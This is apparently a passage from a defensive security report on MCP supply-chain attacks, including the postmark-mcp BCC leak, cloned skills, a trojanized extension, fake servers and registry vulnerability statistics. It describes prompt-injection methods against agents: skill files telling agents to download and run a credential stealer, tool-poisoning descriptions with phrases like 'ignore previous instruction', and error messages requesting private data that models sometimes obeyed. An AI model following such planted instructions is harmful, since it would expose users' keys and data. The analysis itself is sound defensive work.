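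The history of databases suggests a middle position. For years, web developers were supposed to clean user input before putting it into a database query, and many forgot. Libraries then offered a way to send the query and the user's data separately, which made the safe method about as easy as the unsafe one. This changed what developers did by default, and the libraries didn't have to recognize malicious queries.

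One such proposal, from OX, would require developers who want to run arbitrary commands to set an option in the code that says so. The usual objection, which VentureBeat sets out at length, is that restricting STDIO would defeat its purpose or move the attack into the program it launches. That is persuasive against a filter but not against such an option, because every existing launch would work again after one added line.

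But the benefit would be modest, because LangFlow's developers meant to let users add local servers and would probably have set the option. A reviewer at the wholesaler could still find the risky places more easily, by searching the code for one phrase instead of tracing every path from a web form to the launch function.

The application's developers therefore carry most of the responsibility, though the kits' maintainers could reasonably do more to make the danger visible. The specification can do less than the phrase "protocol-level fix" suggests, because the command runs before the protocol begins and a change to MCP's messages can't stop it. A change to one kit protects only the applications built on that kit. Anthropic also no longer makes the decision alone, since a foundation took over the protocol a month before OX made contact.

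### Possible fixes and what they break

The most popular fix is a list of allowed commands, but it is easy to get wrong. OX wants the kits to block shells, download tools and similar programs by default. That is a list of forbidden programs, and such lists leave gaps, as happened with AWS's package installer. Flowise did better by permitting only a few programs, but the researchers still got past it in one step because one permitted program, a standard launcher for JavaScript packages, can run other commands when given the right argument. Allowing Python is no safer, since it can run arbitrary code, but a list without these launchers would block a great many legitimate MCP servers.

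A list of complete entries, with the command and all its arguments fixed, does work. OX also suggested this to Anthropic, with the developer defining the entries in advance and the user picking one. But users then can't add a server the developer didn't foresee, which is the purpose of the form in a product like LangFlow. The wholesaler would lose nothing, because its invoice agent only ever needs the same mailbox program.

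OX also proposes "manifest-only execution", in which the application starts a server only as described in a manifest, a file that comes with the server. If the publisher signs the manifest, the application can check who published it and that nobody has altered it since. This would stop a web form or a model from supplying its own command. It would also stop developers from testing servers they have just written, unless the application makes an exception for unsigned ones, and attackers would try to exploit that exception. Somebody has to issue the signing keys and revoke stolen ones. A signature also can't show that a server is harmless, since a dishonest publisher can sign one too.

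Starting a local server in a sandbox limits what a bad command can reach, though the command may still run. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting local servers with minimal rights and restricted access to files and the network, but doesn't require it. However, people often install local servers to reach local files, and any access allowed for a legitimate server is also available to a malicious command run in its place. The mailbox program, for example, needs its mailbox password and a connection to the mail server, so a hostile program in the same sandbox could read the wholesaler's mail, though not the payroll files on the same disk. Sandboxing also works differently on each operating system, which makes it a large addition to a small software kit.

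MCP's guidance requires only one measure, a consent screen, and only for one-click installation. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed the rule nine months before OX published, and it is now final. Before a one-click install, the application must show the exact, full command, warn that it may be dangerous, and let the user refuse. Delimarsky admits that users may approve a malicious command anyway and that attackers can make one look legitimate. Users have even less information when an editor only asks whether to accept a change to a settings file.

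Consent has a more basic limit on a public server, where the person filling in the form may be an attacker who will approve their own command. A consent screen only protects users from commands that somebody else chose. It also doesn't suit the invoice agent, which runs when nobody is at a screen.

A simpler option for hosted products is to refuse all STDIO entries. Customers of an online service rarely need to start programs on the provider's machines and can connect to a remote MCP server instead. The software that handles the request has to enforce the refusal, not just the form. Refusing these entries breaks the product for people who install the same software on their own computers and want local servers, so the developer needs a setting that distinguishes hosted from local installations.

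### What has changed since the disclosure

The specification's rules for launching servers are essentially unchanged. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists everything new in the July version, and none of it restricts what a STDIO entry may start. On May 1, VentureBeat reported that the official kits had added neither a command list nor manifest-only execution. Model Context Protocol announced in July that the four main kits supported the new version, but that support did not require any new launch restrictions.

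The written guidance has changed more. Nine days after OX first made contact in January 2026, Anthropic revised the project's security policy to advise caution with STDIO connectors. The researchers told VentureBeat that this "didn't fix anything". In the same article, Carter Rees, an AI executive at the software company Reputation, called the revision a meaningful step but argued that guidance is no substitute for a technical control. He said companies should treat STDIO like direct command access to a production machine.

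Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* now states that the kits don't protect an application from a malicious local server, or the server from a malicious application, because each already has extensive power over the other. It adds that "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox". This is accurate, but it is about the two programs at either end of the connection. In OX's cases, the attacker is a third party who chooses one of those programs, and the policy's summary of the STDIO boundary doesn't discuss that situation.

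More may follow, since the project's Security Interest Group, a forum for threats specific to MCP, lists process isolation for STDIO among the topics it shares with other groups (Model Context Protocol). For now, the repairs are in individual products. LiteLLM, a gateway that gives applications access to many language models, added a list of allowed commands even though exploiting its flaw required a login. Updating LiteLLM protects the wholesaler from that flaw, but the wholesaler's own developers would still have to fix the internal web page where staff paste in configurations.

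## The postmark-mcp package: a tool server that turned malicious

The postmark-mcp package was an MCP server for sending email. From September 17, 2025, it also sent its publisher a hidden copy of every message. The security company Koi discovered this and called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Developers installed it themselves, so the attacker didn't have to find a way to choose the command that an application runs, unlike the outsiders in the cases that OX Security collected. Attackers have since used AI skills, an editor extension and GitHub repositories in similar ways, and some of their methods get past controls that would have stopped postmark-mcp.

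### Fifteen clean versions in two days

Companies use Postmark, a service owned by ActiveCampaign, to send email from their software. Postmark had put the code for an MCP server on GitHub but had never published it on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, so the name "postmark-mcp" was free there. According to The Hacker News, somebody copied the code and uploaded it to npm under that name on September 15, 2025. Unlike the attackers who later hijacked the genuine LiteLLM package, this attacker did not have to break into the real developer's account.

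The first fifteen versions of postmark-mcp did what Postmark's code did. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, added one line that put the publisher's address in the BCC (blind carbon copy) field of every outgoing email, where other recipients couldn't see it. Koi's monitoring software flagged the change. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) dates Koi's report to September 25, and a day later OSV's *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025) listed versions 1.0.16 and later as malicious. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* also flags version 1.0.18 as malware, so updating to it didn't help.

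The publisher didn't answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. That stopped new installations from the registry, but existing copies of version 1.0.16 or later keep adding the hidden recipient until someone uninstalls them.

Postmark stated that it "had absolutely nothing to do with this package" and that its service was unaffected. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials sent by email. Even after the package is removed, an access key in a copied email keeps working until its owner replaces it.

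Koi describes this as a pattern in which a tool is legitimate for months, becomes essential to a team and then turns into malware. But by The Hacker News's dates, the package was legitimate for only two days. The developer could hardly have earned anyone's trust with fifteen releases in that time. This suggests an attack planned from the start more than an honest developer who changed his mind, a possibility Koi also considered.

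### How many people lost email

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads in total | 1,643 | Count |
| Downloads per week | About 1,500 | Count |
| Organizations affected | About 300 | Koi's estimate: 20% of the weekly downloads |
| Emails copied per day | 3,000 to 15,000 | Koi's estimate: 10 to 50 emails from each organization |

The two counts are so close because the package was probably online for only about ten days. The figure of "1,500 a week" is therefore based on little more than one week and doesn't show a steady flow of new users.

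Koi calls its estimates guesswork. It counted each download as a separate organization, although automated downloads inflate such counts. Some downloads were of clean versions, and Koi assumed, without measuring, that 20% of all downloads were in use. The true number of victims could be far below 300. Nobody has published a count of victims or of copied emails. Koi's statement that all 1,500 weekly downloads are "still compromised" is unreliable because it contradicts its own 20% assumption.

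### Why the usual checks missed it

A developer who looked up the publisher would have found a software engineer in Paris who used his real name, had a GitHub profile full of ordinary projects and maintained 31 other packages. This was good evidence that he was a real programmer, but it didn't show that he worked for Postmark. Attackers can also invent such a history. In early 2026, Straiker, an AI agent security company, found that attackers had cloned an MCP server for the Oura health ring, made up contributors to the clone and submitted it to a public registry.

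Testing wouldn't have helped much either, because the tool sent email as expected. Suppose the wholesaler lets its invoice agent send payment confirmations through Postmark. A developer tests this by sending herself a message, and it arrives with nothing unusual in it.

The agent could not see the extra recipient. The model supplied a recipient, a subject and body text. The server's code then added the BCC address, sent the email and reported that it had been sent. The tool's description was harmless, so this was not tool poisoning. A person approving every call would have seen only what the model supplied.

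Scanners that rely on CVE numbers had no CVE entry to match against postmark-mcp. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) gives no CVE number, and OSV lists malicious packages under a separate number series. To get warnings about such packages, a company has to subscribe to a source that covers them.

### Which control would have worked, and when

The easiest control is to check that a package is official before installing it. Postmark advises developers not to use any package that claims to be from Postmark but isn't listed in its official documentation. Anyone who started from Postmark's site would have found no npm package there. The check has to begin at the vendor's site because a search on npm leads to the impostor.

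Small differences in a name matter for the same reason. OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-github (npm)* (2026) describes a June 2026 package meant to catch people looking for @modelcontextprotocol/server-github. On npm, the part before the slash is a scope, and only its owner can publish under it. Someone who leaves out the scope may get a stranger's package. During installation, mcp-server-github sent details of the machine to its author.

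Pinning would have protected few people. A developer who installed postmark-mcp on September 15 or 16 and pinned that version kept a clean copy, but anyone who came later and pinned the latest release kept the malicious line. Requiring new releases to reach a minimum age before installation would have worked better, provided the wait was long enough. Eight days passed between the release of version 1.0.16 and Koi's report, so a one-week wait would have ended a day too early. Waiting also works only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime.

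Comparing the new version with the previous one could have caught the change on the day it appeared, because the only difference was a single line containing an unfamiliar email address. New users could have found the same line by comparing the package with Postmark's code on GitHub. Few companies have the staff to do this for every package, though software can do much of it. Koi sells such software, so it has a commercial interest in its claim that no traditional security tool would have flagged the change.

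Once the package was running, limits on network traffic would have done little to stop the leak, because the hidden copies left through Postmark, which the agent had to reach to send any mail. Least privilege wouldn't have helped either, since the package misused the one permission it needed.

A rule on outgoing mail could have blocked or reported messages to recipients who weren't on an approved list. But the rule has to run on a system the mail passes through, and mail sent through Postmark may never reach the company's own mail server. The wholesaler could instead compare Postmark's delivery records with the recipients in its agent's logs, which should reveal the extra address from the first email on.

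### Skills that turned malicious while they were trending

A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how an attacker cloned the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, in July 2026. The clones appeared on skills.sh, a public directory run by the cloud company Vercel.

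The cloned skills were harmless when the directory first listed them on July 5. On July 11 the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program searched more than 100 places where developers keep passwords and keys. Because the skills kept their names, their earlier installs made the malicious versions look popular. They reached eighth place on the trending list the same day.

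As with postmark-mcp, the attacker borrowed a trusted name and waited before changing the contents. But this time the agent itself did the damage, by following instructions in plain English. The main skill files described only legitimate tasks, so a reviewer who read only those would have found nothing wrong. The harmful instruction was in a secondary file that agents open when they need to install Paperclip. Comparing versions would have revealed the new file. Pinning is weaker here, because a team that fixed the skill's text to one version would still have had no control over the program that agents downloaded by following it.

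The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, Python's public package index. Outside researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for 22 days after they turned malicious, until Zenity Labs reported them and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of the report. Because the same attacker spread similar malware through both channels, the comparison is unusually fair, and it suggests that researchers watch package registries much more closely than skill directories.

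By the removal on August 2, the directory showed more than 1.7 million installs for the cloned skills. Zenity Labs warns that this figure is the total installs of many related skills, not a count of people, so the number of victims is unknown. Copies may remain in other repositories and on users' machines. On August 6, Zenity (2026) announced finding dozens of malicious skills in public registries.

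### A tampered copy under the genuine name

On October 29, 2026, an attacker put malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the extension marketplace of Cursor, the AI code editor. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, explains that the attacker used a stolen credential to place the files directly on the cache that serves the marketplace's downloads. The files carried the extension's real name rather than a look-alike, so a careful user who checked the publisher would have seen nothing wrong.

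OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026), an analysis from the following day, found that only one file differed from the normal extension. It also reported that the official extension had been compromised on Open VSX, the public registry behind Cursor's marketplace, but Cursor later established that Open VSX never had the malware and that Anthropic had not published it. Cursor's account is more reliable on this point because Cursor could inspect its own cache. Because the Open VSX copy was clean, comparing the download with it could have exposed the tampering.

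The extension tried to give the attacker a permanent remote login to the user's computer. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, this failed on most machines because turning on the login service requires administrator rights. But the extension still added the attacker's key, left scripts running in the background and sent out details about the machine. Uninstalling it may not be enough, so Cursor has published scripts that remove what it leaves behind. The malicious copies were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one. The attacker's server is now offline.

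The theft of the credential began with recordings of agent sessions that Cursor had shared with Fireworks, an outside company that ran and trained models for it. A small number of the recordings contained credentials that nobody had removed. According to Cursor, Fireworks exposed the key that gave access to the recordings, and the attacker used the credentials in them to get into Cursor's internal tools.

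### Fake servers that act before the first tool call

The fake MCP servers that the security company Apiiro reported on November 26, 2026, were presented as tools for checking a trader's points on two cryptocurrency exchanges, Lighter and Aster. Victims had to copy the code from GitHub and add the server to the settings of an agent such as Claude or Cursor. When the agent started the server on a Windows machine, the server installed one program that steals data and another that replaces copied cryptocurrency addresses with the attackers' own.

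The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports that in Apiiro's test of the fake exchange tools, starting the server was enough to run the malware, before the agent made its first tool call. Postmark-mcp did harm only when an agent sent an email, so a company that installed it but never used it lost nothing. For the fake exchange tools, a prompt asking the user to approve a tool call would have come too late, and scanners for npm and similar registries would have missed the code because it came straight from a repository. Reading the code before running it, or running it in a sandbox with no access to wallets or passwords, would have been more useful.

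The attackers also faked the signs of a healthy project. A bot wrote 26,407 of the 26,511 changes to the repositories that Apiiro measured. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on them, 1,222 appeared to have been created in batches. This activity seems to have raised the repositories' ranking in GitHub's search, where one of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might plausibly run. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports 36 live repositories.

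The attackers' 23 wallet addresses have received about $49,900 since February. That figure is the total of incoming payments, not victims' losses, and Apiiro has not said how many victims there were. Some of the money may be unrelated to MCP, because an earlier campaign spread the same malware by other means.

Agents may now find such repositories without a person searching for them. Island, which makes a browser for businesses, confirmed about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories in another campaign. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers. In Island's tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all brought up malicious repositories without being given a link. A company that lets an agent look for its own tools therefore can't rely on the agent to check who published them.

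## The public MCP registry: how common weaknesses are and how often servers change

The official MCP Registry is a public catalog of MCP servers that the protocol's maintainers opened in September 2025. Publishers must prove they control the GitHub account or internet domain in a server's name, so the developer behind postmark-mcp could not have listed it there under Postmark's domain. But nobody reviews a server's code before the server is listed, and an entry doesn't show what the server's tools do.

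In August 2026, Kraishan, a researcher at Texas Tech University, copied the whole public MCP registry and scanned the code of two thirds of its servers. About 7.6% of the scanned servers appear to have a high-severity weakness, usually a careless network setting. Among servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination without changing any identifier. Neither figure estimates how many servers are malicious.

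### What the registry checks and what it stores

The registry stores information about servers but not their code. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, an entry contains the server's name, a description, instructions for starting it and its location, which is either a package on a site such as npm or the address of a remote server. The maintainers expect marketplaces to copy the entries, perhaps once an hour, and add their own ratings or security checks. They don't intend AI applications to read the registry directly.

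A server's name shows whether its publisher proved control of a domain or only of a GitHub account. Only the owner of example.com can publish names that begin with "com.example", while someone with just a GitHub account gets a name that begins with "io.github" and the account name. Errico and colleagues warn that the registry may give users a false sense of security and consider a listed server no more trustworthy than any other community package. That judgment is slightly too harsh on servers under a vendor's own domain, which a careful reader can tell apart from imitations, but it is fair for most of the catalog. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) found that 71.8% of names were of the GitHub kind.

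Proof that someone controls an account is also weak evidence of who controlled it last year. GitHub releases a deleted account's name after 90 days, and anyone can then register it. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) searched four unofficial registries for abandoned names. They found 212 servers whose links led to deleted accounts that a stranger could register, and 304 whose owners had renamed their accounts and left the old names free. The official registry blocks people who don't control a name, but someone who has taken over an abandoned one might pass the same check.

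The registry also tries to confirm that the publisher owns the package behind an entry. For a container image, it checks that a label in the image matches the server's name (Model Context Protocol). GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) describe a flaw in this check. If the site hosting the image rejected the registry's request because of a rate limit, the registry accepted the entry without checking the label. For other package types, it treated a failed request as an error. Anyone who runs a copy of the registry's software should check whether their version is affected.

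None of these checks shows whether the code is safe. The registry leaves security scanning to package sites such as npm and to the marketplaces. Tadas Antanavicius, a registry maintainer, said in a Socket article that the project was deferring code scanning and measures against tool poisoning to later versions. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they don't remove servers merely for having security vulnerabilities. A removed entry normally stays readable with the status "deleted", so each marketplace has to check the status and remove the server from its own listings.

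Publishers can't edit a version once it is in the registry. They have to publish any change as a new version with a new number (Model Context Protocol), which leaves a public history. But that history omits tool definitions (the names, descriptions and arguments of a server's tools), which the model relies on most. None of the 72,606 version records that Kraishan collected contain them, because the registry's format has no place for them. A reviewer can still compare two releases of a local server's package, but the operator of a remote server can rewrite its tools without leaving any trace in the registry.

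### How the census worked

The registry held 21,643 servers when Kraishan copied it. Of these, 17,190 named a usable GitHub repository, and Kraishan obtained code for 14,353. Most of the other repositories no longer existed. Kraishan rightly excluded the servers without code, about a third of the registry, from the percentages instead of counting them as clean, so the results don't show how that third compares.

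The scanner read up to 40 files from each repository, skipped tests and demonstrations, and looked for 31 text patterns, in eight classes, that suggest a weakness. Kraishan did not run any of the servers or contact any that were online.

A text pattern is a crude test, so many of the findings were false alarms. To measure how many, Kraishan checked a sample by hand. It had 414 items: 294 findings, with 42 from each of seven classes, and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. The eighth class, tool poisoning, had no findings to check. The share of checked findings that turn out to be real is the scanner's precision, and Kraishan used it to correct the results:

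corrected share = (flagged servers ÷ scanned servers) × precision

The scanner flagged 152 of 14,353 servers (1.06%) for command injection. Only 7 of the 42 findings that Kraishan checked were real, a precision of 0.17. Multiplying the flagged share by this precision gives a corrected share of about 0.18%, or roughly 25 servers.

| Weakness | What the code does | Severity | Flagged | Precision | Corrected |
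|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated exposure | Accepts network connections too freely | High | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | Accepts any version of a package | Low | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Unvalidated fetch | Fetches web addresses without checking them, which allows SSRF | Medium | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | Lets outside text become part of a command | High | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
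| Ambient authority | Takes broader permissions than it needs | Medium | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Insecure secrets | Handles passwords or keys carelessly | Medium | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
| Token passthrough | Forwards the caller's credential to another service | High | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | Hides instructions to the model in a tool's description | High | 0% | None | None |

Pattern matching has high precision for weaknesses visible in a single line of code, such as a dependency with no version number, but low precision for those that depend on the rest of the program. For example, a pattern can find a line that runs a command, but matching that line doesn't show whether untrusted input ever reaches it.

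Other scanners have different error rates. Using a tool that analyzes code structure, Li and Gao flagged 833 servers in the four unofficial registries. They checked 41 by hand and found a real weakness in 37, a precision of about 90%. Kraishan also cites Hasan and colleagues, who reported vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 servers. These studies can't be read together as a trend, because differences between them may come from the scanners.

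### How far to trust the corrected figures

One person assigned all the labels, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have disagreed. The samples are also small. With 42 findings, the precision for command injection could plausibly be between 0.08 and 0.31, and the corrected share between 0.09% and 0.32%.

Kraishan describes the corrected shares as lower bounds because the formula removes false alarms but doesn't account for weaknesses the scanner missed. The formula also applies the precision of a single finding to a whole server. This makes the results slightly low too, because a server with three findings of one kind is more likely to have at least one real weakness than a server with one.

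The missed weaknesses may matter more than Kraishan suggests. Of the 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, two contained a real problem, both cases of token passthrough. That is a miss rate of 1.7% per file, which Kraishan treats as small, but the scanner read 248,817 files. If the 120 were typical, about 4,000 files would contain a weakness that the scanner missed, whereas it flagged only 98 servers for token passthrough. Two files are far too few to support that estimate, and the sample may not have been typical. Still, the 0.54% figure for token passthrough should be read as a minimum, and the upper limit is unknown.

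### Mostly careless settings

The scanner flagged 15.2% of servers for at least one weakness and 11.1% for at least one high-severity weakness. After correction, the high-severity share falls to about 7.6%. Adding the corrected shares for the three high-severity classes the scanner found gives nearly the same result, because servers rarely have more than one class of weakness.

Unauthenticated exposure accounts for about nine tenths of that total. The code of these servers accepts connections from any network, lets any website call the server, or turns off the login. Kraishan blames the templates and frameworks that developers start from, because these settings are often the easiest way to get a server working. If so, safer defaults in a few frameworks would help more than fixing servers one by one.

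A server whose code accepts connections from everywhere may still be closed to strangers, because developers who package a server in a container often choose that setting on purpose and put a gateway with a login in front of it. However, Errico and colleagues cite the security company Knostic, which found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet with no authentication. That count can't be turned into a share of the registry, since it comes from the internet at large.

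A server's registry entry shows one warning sign, which is whether it offers SSE, an older connection method that the Model Context Protocol now advises against for new servers. The scanner flagged a high-severity weakness in 44.2% of servers that offer SSE, compared with 12.3% of those that use the current method and 9.3% of those with no remote address. Kraishan thinks SSE is a sign of older, less maintained code. Only 308 of the scanned servers offer it, so users could avoid them without losing much choice.

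### Stars are a weak guide

In the census, a server's number of GitHub stars, which people often use to choose software, had almost no overall relationship with its number of findings. When Kraishan sorted the servers into ten groups by popularity, the share flagged for a high-severity weakness was highest in the second-least popular group (18.6%) and lowest in the most popular group (7.5%). The other eight groups followed no clear order.

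Popularity looks like a more useful signal when similar servers are compared. In a statistical model that held code size and age constant, the odds of a high-severity finding for a server with 1,000 stars were about a fifth of those for a server with none. But popular servers tend to be larger, and larger servers had more findings, partly because the scanner's text patterns have more chances to match in more code. The model also predicts what the scanner flagged, including false alarms. It explained very little of the variation, and neither recent maintenance nor a declared license helped.

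Stars may help the wholesaler choose between two small mail servers that do the same job, but they are a poor reason to skip reading the code.

### An agent with five servers

Suppose the wholesaler's agent used five servers drawn at random from those that Kraishan scanned. Each has a 7.6% chance of a high-severity weakness, and so a 92.4% chance of having none. The chance that all five have none is 0.924 multiplied by itself five times, or about 67%. The chance of at least one weakness is therefore:

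1 − 0.924⁵ ≈ 33%

With the uncorrected 11.1%, the result would be about 45%, which shows how much the false alarms matter once an agent uses several servers.

A company is more likely to pick well-known servers than to choose at random from the census, where the median server has one star. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 17,630 entries from six marketplaces and found that about half were placeholders, abandoned or otherwise invalid. If the scanner's precision is the same for the most popular tenth of servers in the census, about 5% of those have a high-severity weakness, and the chance that at least one of five has one falls to roughly 23%.

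The calculation also assumes that weaknesses in different servers are independent, but servers from the same publisher or template tend to share settings. This similarity lowers the chance that at least one of the five servers has the weakness, but raises the number affected if one does. In the extreme case, where all five are copies of one template, the chance is only 7.6%, but all five would have the weakness.

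The 33% does not measure the chance of being attacked. The wholesaler's mailbox program runs on the agent's own machine and exchanges text directly with the agent. If the program never accepts network connections, a careless network setting in its code does no harm, but the same setting could be serious in a remote server that holds the accounting password.

### Why one study found no tool poisoning and another found 18 cases

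Researchers discuss tool poisoning more than any other attack on MCP, but Kraishan found it in none of the 14,353 scanned servers. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries in mid-2025 and reported suspicious tool descriptions in 18 of them, or about 0.03%, so the two results differ little.

Li and Gao analyzed descriptions only in the four unofficial registries, not for all 67,057 servers. They extracted tools from about 31,000 listings there, some of them duplicates, so the 18 cases are a rate of about 0.06%. They read all 18 and report no working attack among them. Most were demonstrations, such as a server that its author made vulnerable on purpose for teaching. Five were apparently benign servers whose descriptions included instructions for the model to call another tool. For example, the description of a tool for listing emails included an instruction to mark each email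 as handled afterwards. Such instructions are risky when two servers have tools with the same name, but they aren't attacks.

Their method was also broader. It searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instruction", variations on them, and labels meant to draw the model's attention. Kraishan's patterns matched similar signs but excluded innocent uses, such as a description that warns the model not to obey instructions in a document.

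Kraishan calculates that overt poisoning affects at most about 0.03% of servers. That limit is too low, because the scanner found tool descriptions to search in only 4,238 repositories. Applying the same formula to those repositories gives an upper limit of about 0.09%, which is above the rate in the older study. The two results are therefore compatible even with the demonstrations included.

Both studies would miss a careful attacker. Text patterns find known phrases, so an unusually worded or disguised instruction can get past them. A program can also assemble a description while it runs, and Li and Gao note that their software could not extract tools that a server adds while running. The operator of a remote server can publish clean code on GitHub and run different code on the server.

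A server can also mislead the model without using the tool description. Li and Gao built a tool that deliberately failed and returned an error message with a request for private information. They tested it in four AI applications with three widely used models, five times for each combination, and it worked more often than a poisoned description did. The model processes error messages like any other result, but their text need not appear in the tool description, where a scanner could check it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes identified an instruction as abnormal and followed it anyway. The tested models are more than a year old, so the exact success rates probably no longer apply.

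Crude tool poisoning is probably very rare in public server code. But an attacker who wants a particular company's data doesn't need to publish a poisoned server where every scanner can read it, so finding no cases there is little reassurance for a company with valuable data.

### Token passthrough

A well-designed access token specifies the service that may accept it. Token passthrough happens when an MCP server accepts a token not meant for it and forwards the token to another service.

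Suppose the wholesaler connects its agent to the accounting system through a server that a small software firm runs. In the correct arrangement, the agent sends the server a token that works only there. The server checks it, then posts the entry using a second token that the accounting system issued to the server. With passthrough, the agent sends the server its token for the accounting system, and the server forwards that token. This is less work for the developer, and the entry still arrives.

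The firm's server now handles a token that works directly on the accounting system. Anyone who breaks into the server can take the token and use it on the accounting system, bypassing the server's limits and checks. The accounting system's log may also attribute the server's requests to the agent, which makes an investigation harder. And if the server doesn't check which service a token was issued for, a thief can present one stolen elsewhere and use the server as a relay (Model Context Protocol).

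The specification forbids all of this. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires servers to reject tokens that were not issued for them, and a server "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client". The client must name the intended server when it requests a token so that the login service can write that name into the token, but not every login service supports this. The registry doesn't test for compliance, and its policy keeps vulnerable servers listed, so following these rules is up to each developer.

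Kraishan flagged 98 servers for passthrough, of which about 77 are probably real cases. Passthrough and ambient authority combined were more common among remote servers than local ones, at 2.1% against 1.3% before correction. Passthrough is also more dangerous on remote servers, because the forwarded token sits on a machine that the customer doesn't control. A customer such as the wholesaler can't see passthrough from outside, but it can ask the operator which credential the server uses for the accounting system. If the server uses the wholesaler's own credential, the wholesaler should at least limit that credential to posting entries.

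### What changes under a stable name

Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. Just over half had changed their description, packages or remote addresses at some point. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent. The remote address had moved to a different host for 370 servers, or 4.2%.

These percentages leave out the 12,743 servers with a single version, which could not have changed in the registry. As a share of all servers, about 17% had changed silently and 1.7% had moved to another host. Most silent changes are minor. Descriptions can have at most 100 characters, and 36.4% of the servers with several versions had changed theirs, a figure that counts any edit, from a corrected typo to a new stated purpose.

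A move to another host deserves more attention because it can change who receives the agent's data. Kraishan doesn't claim that the 370 moves were malicious and assumes that most were routine. The registry would show the same change whether the accounting vendor had moved its server to a new cloud provider or a thief had taken over the vendor's account and redirected customers, and the customer's software couldn't distinguish the two cases either.

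Whether such a move affects a customer depends on the customer's software. Applications commonly store a remote server's address in their settings, and that address stays the same until someone edits it. Only software that looks the server up again by name would follow the move, though Kraishan writes as if an installed client would do so automatically. Keeping the old address is also risky, because the old host may eventually pass to somebody else.

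Kraishan also found that, among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days, and concluded that a user's review typically describes a server that has already changed. That time seems to be measured from publication, when server authors are still correcting their first listing. The conclusion would therefore hold for someone who installs a server on the day it appears, but less so for a company that adopts it six months later.

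Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that careless development causes both, which would make frequent changes an easy-to-check warning sign. This may be right, but the comparison doesn't appear to account for code size. A large, active project has more versions to compare and more code that could match a pattern.

To close this gap at its source, Kraishan proposes that the registry store tool definitions with each version and show the differences, and that a server's move to another host require the user's consent again. Until these changes are made, an application can record a server's host and package hash when the user first approves them, and raise an alarm if either changes. To detect a remote server that changes its tools but stays at the same address, the application also has to record the tool list. Under the July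 2026 specification, an application may reuse a stored copy of the list for as long as the server permits (Model Context Protocol (2026)), so a security check should request a fresh one.

### Eighty-nine days of the registry

In an August 2026 study, Bharti reconstructed 120 snapshots of the official registry from April 30 to July 28, 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966 in that period. Of the servers present in at least ten intervals between snapshots, 75% never changed their entry. The 5% with the most changes accounted for 61% of all changes.

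Because of this concentration, the common method of extrapolating from the daily change rate overstates how many entries change in a month. On a typical day, about 1.5% of entries changed. If changes were spread randomly across servers, 36% of entries would have changed within 30 days. The actual figure was 11.9%, because the same servers kept changing. Descriptions changed less often, with 3.3% changing within 30 days.

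New servers changed the most. Among those that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate of change fell by about two thirds between the first week and the tenth. This supports the view that many early changes are developers making initial adjustments. Overall, Bharti found that 25% of servers changed, compared with 21% of the whole registry in Kraishan's census. Kraishan's "half of servers changed" refers only to servers with several versions. The agreement is only rough because the two studies use different periods and definitions.

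Bharti examined how a company that scans the registry can keep its results current. Rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would catch about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and none of the newly added servers. Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description, rechecking a server whenever its hash changes, and rechecking the whole catalog at regular intervals.

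Bharti has a commercial interest in the findings because he owns mcpindex.ai, a paid service that scans registry descriptions and now uses the method the study recommends. He discloses this interest, and anyone can recalculate most of the results from the published data and code. A revised version of the study corrects five claims in the first, including one that had understated the number of daily rechecks by about half. Bharti also reports that 4% of the service's verdicts referred to descriptions that were no longer published, and that about half of those verdicts were already out of date when the service issued them. The other results are easier to believe because he published these unflattering ones.

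Bharti's interest matters more for what the study measures. Bharti's service reads the 100-character description, but the model chooses tools from the longer descriptions that the server sends. Bharti says that the data don't cover those, and that a server may have changed its tools even if its entry never changes. The wholesaler has only a few servers to watch, so it doesn't need a ranking or a sampling plan. It can request every tool list each morning before the invoice agent starts, compare each list with the approved copy, and hold the invoices back if anything differs.

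## n8n: a workflow tool that holds the keys to many systems

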